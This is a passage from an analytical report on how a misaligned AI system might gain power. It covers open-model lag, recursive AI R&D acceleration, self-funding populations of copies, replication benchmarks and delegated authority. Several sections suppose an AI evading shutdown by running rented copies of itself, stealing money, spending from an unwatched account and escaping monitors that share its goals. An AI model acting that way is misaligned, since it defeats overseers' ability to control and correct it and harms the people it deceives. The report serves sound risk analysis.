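Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give another measure of how long a lead lasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Four months may be an underestimate, because gaining 8 points at 14 points a year would take nearly seven months.

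Other measures also suggest a longer lag. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry reported that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which are important to a system trying to steal money or computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers can't train their models to pass.

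The lag of open models isn't reliably shrinking either. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads disappear within months, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Yet the lag of open models widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, even though many of the best ones are Chinese. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep becoming able to do new and more valuable tasks.

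A model that lags by half a year can still be dangerous. Epoch AI also reports that GLM 5.3, an open model, worked out how to attack the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each working attack cost about $1,000. A misaligned system could pay for this from the shop's unwatched account, although Firefox's developers could use the same model to find the weaknesses first.

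Ownership of AI computing power is much more concentrated than these changes of leader might suggest. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, five large technology companies owned over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Such companies' spending on data centres and other equipment had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. The supply of chips is even more concentrated, since Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. The top model can lose its place in a day, but rivals need much longer to build a chip factory or a large data centre.

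Customers also switch products more slowly than the rankings change. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude was still used far less than ChatGPT, even though its usage had just risen by more than 40%. Two months later, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the index.

This combination makes a takeover by one slightly better model look unlikely, because its rivals would have similar abilities within weeks or months. It is less reassuring about a system that gained control of a large share of the computers, because that system could keep its advantage after losing its lead in ability and could run whichever model was best at the time.

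### Why haven't corporations taken over?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace questions whether power leads to more power, given that no corporation rules the world. She takes a standard argument for catastrophic risk from AI and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, such as revenue, that differ from what people in general want, and they can do things far beyond the ability of any individual. The argument therefore implies that they should find it easier than individuals to gain power and resources, and should gradually take control of the future.

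Corporations cause serious problems, but most people don't regard them as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace argues that if something holds corporations back, such as their dependence on human workers, the case for AI risk needs to mention it and show that it wouldn't hold back AI systems too. She doesn't conclude that AI must be safe. She also doubts that whoever has more control now will tend to have a larger share of it later, and says she knows of no theoretical reason to expect this. Hall's evidence on company growth fits that doubt.

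One reply is that corporations need people to carry out their plans. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that even a tobacco company consists of humans who might refuse to go along with a plan that would kill them too. Executives also have their own interests. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the managers who arranged it would risk prison. A reader's comment on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* adds that large corporate conspiracies tend to leak, while an AI would not have this trouble coordinating with itself.

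Corporations also can't copy their best workers or make them think faster. Hiring more people helps with work that is easy to divide, such as designing an airliner. But according to Arbital, a company the size of Microsoft probably couldn't have beaten the world champion at Go in 2010, because it would have played little better than its strongest employee. An AI system with more computers might think faster, run more copies of itself and improve its own algorithms. But corporations can now copy AI systems too, so this reply applies mainly to past corporations.

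The law is a further limit, since courts can fine a company, break it up or imprison its directors. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that before punishing an AI, a court must know which one caused the harm. This is difficult when AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. Punishing one copy might not deter the others. But courts can still act against the people who own the computers, who can turn the system off if they know where it is.

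The history of the East India Company suggests that legal limits matter a great deal. The company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants. It used its profits to hire soldiers, who won territory, and it taxed that territory to hire more soldiers. By the early 19th century it had an army of about 200,000 and controlled much of India. Parliament gradually restricted the company, and the British government took over its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion. The company had turned money into political control over millions of people in a place where the law did little to stop it, and it lost that control to a stronger state.

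States may be a better comparison than corporations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies to Grace that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. They have armies and can change the laws that bind others. But neither rules the world, partly because each has to contend with the other. This supports the view that strong rivals can limit an actor that few laws constrain. However, governments depend on human soldiers and officials, just as companies depend on human staff.

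These replies identify real differences, but only of degree. A misaligned system that still needs people for physical work also depends on human cooperation, and corporations could become less dependent on that cooperation. If a company replaced its managers, accountants and engineers with copies of one misaligned AI system, far fewer people would be able to refuse an order or report a crime.

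## AI systems that improve AI systems

AI companies already use their systems to do much of the work of building the next ones. If better systems do research that produces still better systems, progress might speed up even without more staff or computers. People who say that an AI could become powerful very quickly often have this feedback loop in mind.

### From one model to the next

A more capable model makes AI research more productive, for instance by writing code and running experiments. That research produces more efficient algorithms, which reach a given level of ability with less computing power. These algorithms make the next model more capable, even if the company trains it on the same computers, and the cycle repeats.

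In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much a better model would have to help research for this loop to accelerate by itself. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Across past models, each 1% increase in computing power went with about 0.065 more points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so it takes a gain of about 15% to add one point. But algorithms get harder to improve. Their efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort behind it, counting both staff and computers. This suggests that after a 15% gain in efficiency, a company needs about 15% more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. If the extra point makes research 15% more productive, the company can maintain that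 rate with the same staff and computers. If the productivity gain is larger, progress accelerates even without more of either.

Nobody has directly measured how much each point raises engineers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't convincingly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

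Since 9% is less than 15%, they conclude that the loop probably can't sustain an acceleration yet, although it seems to be getting stronger. The comparison is fragile, as a few changes to the assumptions show:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Staff account for a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
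| Most of the gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 13% recently |

The tenfold figure comes from another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and using it would reverse their conclusion. But speeding up engineers doesn't provide more computers for experiments, and by one estimate, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model. The last row is based on the assumption that productivity rose by half over the first eight points and then from 1.5 to 4 times its starting level over the next eight.

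All four rows use the engineers' own figure, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs Cunningham, gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic survey. METR's reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and people's difficulty in judging how much AI speeds them up.

### What the companies report

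Most of the other evidence is also self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic itself calls lines of code a poor measure and says the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this much code would still make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

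In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

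Having Claude do a large share of the work doesn't necessarily make research much faster. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the rest, but any step that still needs a human holds up everything else. At Anthropic, that step has been checking the code Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

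OpenAI has published less about how strong this feedback loop is. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by AI systems for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds the systems useful, but it measures an input to research, not the results. The company aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up below that level, but a private version gave this conclusion with less certainty. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the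 threshold.

On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company changed its position the next day, telling investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

The most independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current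 acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests also have clear answers, unlike much real work. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up might help other developers go faster.

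Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with this loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR likewise thought factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025.

### What a doubled pace means

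Progress could double in speed even if the loop were too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that new staff and computers alone would raise a company's score by 10 points a year. If each point makes research 9% more productive, and gaining another point requires a 15% increase in productivity, those 10 points lead to 6 more, which lead to 3.6 more, and so on. The total approaches 25 points a year, or 2.5 times the original pace. Doubling the pace would require a productivity gain of only 7.5% per point. The faster pace would last only while the company kept adding staff and computers.

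METR's result therefore fits the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues fairly well. It doesn't rule out a stronger feedback loop, because the full effect takes several generations of models to appear. Burtsev argues that to test for one, researchers need to measure how much each generation helps develop the next and how much harder research has become.

The newest staff polls might suggest a stronger loop, but they have the same problems as the earlier surveys, and METR cautioned that they were unreliable, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the internal model scored less than five points higher than Mythos 5, the reported productivity gain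 would be more than 15% per point.

### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other development, and only 10% for final training runs. If AI systems produced far more ideas than a company could test, extra ideas might add little.

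Suppose AI gives a company 100 times as much thinking but no more computers. Research might go 10 times as fast if careful thought can replace many experiments, but only twice as fast if thought is a poor substitute for them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If thinking and experiments start out equally important, the elasticity is 1 in the tenfold case and 0.5 in the twofold case.

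Two works from 2025 are central to this dispute. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that past discoveries haven't made new ones easy enough to find for algorithmic progress to accelerate by itself, so better software alone could drive an acceleration only if AI also did the research. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from changes in relative prices how well researchers and computers can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

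Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow as models do. If a test on a small model shows what will work on a large one, a company can run many small tests. If only large tests are informative, each test needs more computing power as models grow, and the same computers can run fewer of them.

Computing power could also limit how useful a new algorithm is. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and others that many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop making models more capable if computing power stopped growing. However, researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected to have more computers each year. If they had a fixed number, they might look for different kinds of algorithms, as university laboratories already do.

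Spending more on research by AI agents can also bring diminishing returns. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task where each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labor. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. A more capable model might make more progress before reaching that point.

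METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding also covers only a year, and Anthropic is still adding computers, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the company couldn't get more.

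If the need to run experiments limits progress, whoever owns the most computers benefits most from the loop. If good ideas can replace experiments, a small actor has a better chance, although a large company can still run many more copies of its AI researchers.

### Who keeps the gains?

So far, the gains from AI systems that improve AI systems have gone mainly to the companies that develop them. If Claude finds a more efficient algorithm, Anthropic decides whether to use it, trains the next model on computers it controls, and can inspect that model before deploying it. Claude influences something very valuable without owning it, as a purchasing officer does when approving $50 million of a company's spending.

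Anthropic can also slow the loop down. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check whether it has delayed anything. Anthropic had also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and that risk gives it a reason to keep such pauses short.

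A misaligned system outside a laboratory would have more freedom but far fewer computers. Carlsmith writes in note 156 of his report that such a system could lack the computing power that frontier training requires. The online shop's AI system might rent enough computers to run copies of itself, but it couldn't afford to train a better successor from scratch. It could switch to newer open models as companies released them, but so could everyone else. A faster loop inside the companies would also leave it further behind. A system that lags the leading models by six months is 7 points behind if they gain 14 points a year, and 14 points behind if they gain 28.

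A misaligned system inside a company has access to the loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, but the company owns the resulting models. The system would benefit from them only if they shared its goals. Otherwise it would be helping to build its own rivals, which gives it a reason to distrust its successors. If it tried to influence their goals, the company might notice.

The new models might share its goals without any such attempt. If a flaw in a company's training methods produces misaligned goals, and the company uses the same methods again, the next model might end up with similar goals. The series of models would then be gaining ability as a whole, so no single system would have to outlast its replacement. The company would have to find the flaw in its methods, because there would be no plot to discover. But the same methods could produce different goals each time, in which case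 the models might have little reason to help one another.

The company would also have to miss the problem, but people can directly inspect only a tiny part of the research. Anthropic reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but the company could lose much of its protection if the AI systems that check a misaligned system's work shared its goals.

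Faster progress leaves less time to find such problems. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. A 90-day review starting when the July model was ready would have ended in October, around the time Anthropic finished the third. A compulsory wait would slow the whole sequence, but if research continued during the review, Anthropic might find a flaw only after two more models had inherited it.

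The same AI systems can help people find these flaws, so the risk depends on whether oversight improves as quickly as capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes ways for companies to track this, because existing tests mostly measure capability. Anthropic has reported that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative. The company also cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of its safety effort, since some safety research depends more on people.

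Even if every new model shared the same misaligned goals and nobody noticed, the company could still switch off the computers the models ran on. The models would be more capable, but to keep those gains they would also need money, computing power or authority that the company couldn't take back.

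## Money, computing power and copies

A company can switch off a misaligned AI system that runs on the company's own computers. But if the system has money, it can rent other computers, run copies of itself on them, and spend what the copies earn on more computers. The online shop's AI system began this loop with its first $1,000. How far the loop could go depends mainly on how much each copy earns, how much a new copy costs, and how quickly people find the copies and shut them down.

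### A population of copies

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy earns $6 a day after paying for its computer, and a new copy costs $300 to start. A hundred copies earn $600 a day, enough to start two more, so the population grows by 2% a day. If people shut down 1% of the copies each day, the population grows by 1% a day and doubles in about 70 days. If they shut down 3% a day, it shrinks.

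For a population of N copies, the rate of growth is

dN/dt = (m/c − h)N

where m is a copy's daily profit, c is the cost of starting a new one, and h is the share that people shut down each day. The loop strength is exactly 1, so the population doesn't need to reach a minimum size before it can grow. But a small population can still die out through bad luck. A single copy needs 50 days to save $300. If people have a 1% chance of finding it each day, it has about a 60% chance of lasting that long. At least one of ten copies would almost certainly survive for 50 days if people had to find each copy separately, but perhaps not if freezing one bank account stopped them all.

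Suppose a copy takes in $30 a day and pays $24 for its computer, leaving a $6 profit that could easily disappear. If the price of its work falls by 10%, the profit falls by half, and the population earns only enough to replace the 1% of copies it loses each day. A 12.5% rise in the cost of renting computers would have the same effect.

The copies also compete with one another for customers. Suppose the profit per copy falls steadily as the population grows, and reaches zero at K copies. The equation becomes

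dN/dt = 0.02N(1 − N/K) − hN

and growth stops at

N = K(1 − h/0.02)

With 1% daily losses, growth stops at K/2. If K is 10,000, the results are:

| Copies lost each day | Population at first | Final population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Doubles in 47 days | 7,500 |
| 1% | Doubles in 70 days | 5,000 |
| 1.5% | Doubles in 139 days | 2,500 |
| 3% | Halves in 69 days | 0 |

At 5,000 copies, each one earns $3 a day, so the population earns $15,000. It also loses 50 copies a day, and replacing them costs the whole $15,000. To save money for anything else, such as a factory or a political campaign, the system would have to run fewer copies. It could save the most with 2,500 copies, about $3,750 a day or $1.4 million a year. This would be a good income for a criminal gang but is tiny compared with a large company's budget. To save $1 billion a year, the system would need a market with a K of about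 7.3 million. A population of copies could therefore be hard to get rid of without ever becoming rich enough to threaten a government.

K would rise if the copies learned to do new kinds of work, and fall if other businesses entered the same market. Lawful companies would have an advantage because they can run similar copies without anyone trying to shut them down. With 1% daily losses, the misaligned system needs each copy to earn $3 a day to replace the copies it loses. A company that loses 0.1% of its copies a day to breakdowns needs only 30 cents per copy per day, plus a normal profit. Companies could keep adding copies until the price of the work was too low for the misaligned system to replace its lost copies, even if it reinvested everything it earned.

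Stealing money would avoid this competition. A theft of $300,000 would also immediately pay for 1,000 copies, a number that a single copy would take almost two years to reach with 1% daily losses. But if the copies then had to fund themselves through ordinary work, their population would still stop at the same ceiling.

### Can AI agents run a profitable business?

In early tests, AI agents often failed to make any profit. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't work out how to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and then sent an emergency email complaining that it was still being charged fees.

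The first real shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* also lost money. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the products and prices for a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, while people restocked the shelves. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss. It agreed to stop giving discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, but started again within days.

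Weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. By then the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. But people still had to approve purchases, deliver the goods and step in when customers tricked the agents. When the staff voted on a name for a second AI agent that would act as chief executive, the shopkeeping agent mistakenly announced that an employee had been elected to the job.

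Larger trials in 2026 lost money again. Andon Labs, the company that had helped run Anthropic's shop, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude and supervises human staff. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff, so it had to close.

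Andon Labs also put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in roughly its first month the café made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000. The agent arranged the electricity, permits and suppliers, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees.

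These losses are weaker evidence than they seem, because a human owner might also lose money in the first few months, when a business has to pay for equipment and stock. If the San Francisco shop paid its own rent, that would explain about $30,000 of the loss. Andon Labs was also trying to find out where agents fail, and profit wasn't its main aim. Still, neither business had earned money it could use to start a second one.

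Simulations make it easier to compare agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the original test, in which agents run a vending business for a simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, but even the best models make only a small fraction of that.

In August 2026, Andon Labs published a version in which three agents competed and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This is about 18% of the human estimate, though the competing agents had to share customers. The agents tried to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Different AI systems may therefore find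 it hard to act together, even when they would all profit from it.

A larger simulation had more encouraging results. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, gave each agent 40,000 yuan and 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days. The agents set prices, ordered stock in advance, and paid 35 yuan for each day on which someone visited a machine. Shi and colleagues based customer demand on sales records from real machines, but they chose the profit margins themselves. They tested five models three times each, and compared them with an ordinary program that restocked the machines according to fixed rules:

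| Operator | Final assets (yuan) | Gain per dollar of AI computing (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 1,117 |
| Ordinary program | 211,000 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 1,920 |

All 15 runs ended with more than 40,000 yuan, so all five models could make a profit under these conditions. But only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the ordinary program. An AI system that makes a profit can still earn less than a competitor with much simpler software.

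GPT-6.1 Sol multiplied its assets almost eightfold, an average of 1.1% a day. The population of copies needs to grow by 1% a day just to make up for its losses. In 13 of the 15 runs, the agents' assets grew by less per day in a late month than in an early one. This may be partly due to a limit in the test, since the agents couldn't buy more machines. Waste probably also contributed. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, although it already had more than 2,000 in the warehouse.

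The results also give some idea of how well money converts into capability. They imply that GPT-6.1 Sol used about $240 of computing in each run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used about $3. DeepSeek's model earned far more per dollar, but switching to GPT-6.1 Sol would have brought in another 175,000 yuan for about $240 more. A business would easily earn back the extra cost, though it is so small that nearly all of its competitors could afford it too.

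Shops and vending machines may not be the best test of how much a misaligned system could earn, because physical goods need human workers. The shop's system sold programming work instead, which current AI agents do much better. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs that would take humans weeks to write, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. They might be better at doing the work than at running a business that other people are trying to cheat or shut down. Customers who want programs can also buy such work directly from an AI company.

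### When agents bargain with one another

AI systems could also make money by getting better deals than other AI systems. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect companies' agents to deal increasingly with the agents of customers and suppliers, some of them unknown. If more capable agents get better deals, they will make more money, which might pay for more capability.

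Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the first half of this loop with real goods. For one week, 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. The agents bargained without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market to compare models. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. People with the stronger model made about two more deals on average. The stronger model sold the same items for $2.68 more each and bought them for $2.45 less. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

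These differences were large relative to the average item price of about $20. A person who bought an item and then resold it would be $5.13 better off with the stronger model. The choice of model also mattered more than the owner's instructions. Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively, after adjusting for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

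The people who lost money didn't seem to notice. They rated the weaker model's deals 4.06 on average and the stronger model's 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had the weaker model in one mixed market and the stronger model in the other, and 11 of them preferred their results with the weaker one. People who don't know they are getting worse deals have little reason to switch, so the advantage might last longer than it would if customers could easily compare results.

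But the loop in which capability brings wealth and wealth buys more capability is probably weak for anyone limited to models that others can also buy. Once a trader has the best model on sale, more money can't buy a better negotiator. The advantage also shrinks when the other side upgrades. The average price was $24.18 when Claude Opus 4.5 sold to Claude Haiku 4.5, but $18.63 when it sold to another copy of itself. A company that develops its own models could get further ahead by keeping its best negotiating model to itself.

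A misaligned system that relied on open-weight models would often be the weaker bargainer, since those models trail the best closed ones by months. It could still profit from people who use old or cheap agents. However, the participants in Project Deal were colleagues who volunteered to trade small items, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. If large sums were at stake, people might check their agents' deals more carefully, and dishonest agents might have more ways to exploit weaker agents.

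### Making new copies

An AI system that earns money still needs other skills to turn it into working copies of itself. RepliBench, a set of tasks from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests some of these skills, including obtaining computing power, obtaining the file of numbers that makes up a model, and getting a copy to run on a new computer and stay there.

AI models have quickly become better at these tasks. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to start copies and keep them running. UK AISI concluded that these models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world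 conditions.

If a system needs to complete four steps and has a 60% chance at each, it completes all four only about 13% of the time. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each copy in the population model costs about $2,300 instead of $300. The population then grows by only 0.26% a day before losses, so it shrinks if it loses 1% a day. To offset those losses and keep growing, the system would need more than half of its attempts to succeed. With a 90% chance at each step, about two-thirds of attempts would succeed.

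The real tasks could be harder than the tests, because UK AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment companies. UK AISI regards failure on the tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate itself, but doesn't regard success on all of them as proof that it can.

Other studies disagree about how close AI systems are to replicating autonomously. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judged one 2025 study to be weak evidence that models could do this and another to be weak evidence that they couldn't. Neither showed a system that kept replicating without human help while also having to obtain resources and avoid shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that success rates in newer tests rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's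 models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

METR published an early analysis of AI systems that replicate outside human control, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. AI systems have since become much better at the technical steps, so estimates based on 2024 models' abilities probably understate how easily a system could copy itself. The evidence that copies could pay for themselves has improved more slowly. AI agents now make money in simulations, but the shop in San Francisco lost more than half of the $100,000 people gave it.

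Nobody has publicly measured how much a copy could earn in these conditions or how long it would last before people shut it down, and these two numbers matter most in the population model. If a copy earned $6 a day and lasted 100 days on average, it would earn $600, enough to replace itself twice. If it lasted only 40 days, it would earn $240, too little to replace itself once.

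## Trust, delegated authority and political influence

A misaligned AI system has less need to earn money or hide if people give it authority. Suppose the company that owns the online shop had started more cautiously, by letting the system only answer customers' emails. The system does this well, so the company lets it issue refunds, then choose suppliers, then sign contracts. What it learns from each task makes it better at the others. After two years the original staff have left, and only the system knows why the shop uses the suppliers it does. When the company opens a second shop, the system is the obvious choice to run it.

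The longer the company uses the system, the more it trusts the system and the harder the system becomes to replace, so influence leads to more influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a similar loop between one person and an AI adviser. In each round, the person follows the adviser's recommendation with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. ε rises when the person uses the advice and falls when they stop. An adviser can therefore use its current influence to gain more, for instance by giving advice that makes the person want to come back.

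Suppose ε, the probability that a person follows the adviser, starts at 10%. Each week of use moves it a tenth of the way to 100%, and each week without use reduces it by a tenth of its current value. After ten weeks of use, ε is 69%. After ten weeks without use, it falls to 24%. Since ε can't rise above 100%, an adviser that already has one person's full trust can gain more influence only by reaching more people, or people who control more.

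The model leaves out people who use advice to make a plan of their own. A driver whose navigation system recommends an unusual turn might guess that there is traffic ahead and take a different route altogether. She benefits from the system but still chooses her own route.

### Why people would hand over influence despite the danger

In Carlsmith's thought experiment, people keep finding new uses for highly intelligent chimpanzees because anyone who doesn't use them falls behind. The chimpanzees cooperate only because it gets them food. Each new use gives them a little more influence, and eventually some of them may be able to get more food by seizing power than by cooperating, even if they didn't plan this from the start.

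People might give AI systems authority even if they understand the danger. Suppose two rival firms each earn $10 million a year. If only one lets an AI system run its purchasing, that firm can cut its prices and earn $14 million, while the other earns $5 million. If both do, each earns $11 million. Each firm earns more by delegating, whatever the other does, so it has a reason to delegate even if it doesn't believe the system is safe.

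Most of the risk from deploying an AI system falls on people outside the firm that deploys it. A firm may decide that a 0.1% chance of its deployment leading to a disaster is too small to worry about, but a thousand independent deployments with that risk would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one.

Carlsmith acknowledges that competition doesn't always have this effect. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation and the threat of lawsuits have helped keep their standards high. Crashes of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, which gives other manufacturers a strong reason to be careful. These pressures probably work best when failures are visible and come early. They would be less effective against a system that behaved well until it had a great deal of authority.

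Competition also makes it harder to insist on understanding what an AI system is doing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse and permanently give up some of what the AI could do. A firm that always refuses may lose business to one that doesn't.

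### Can AI talk people into giving it more?

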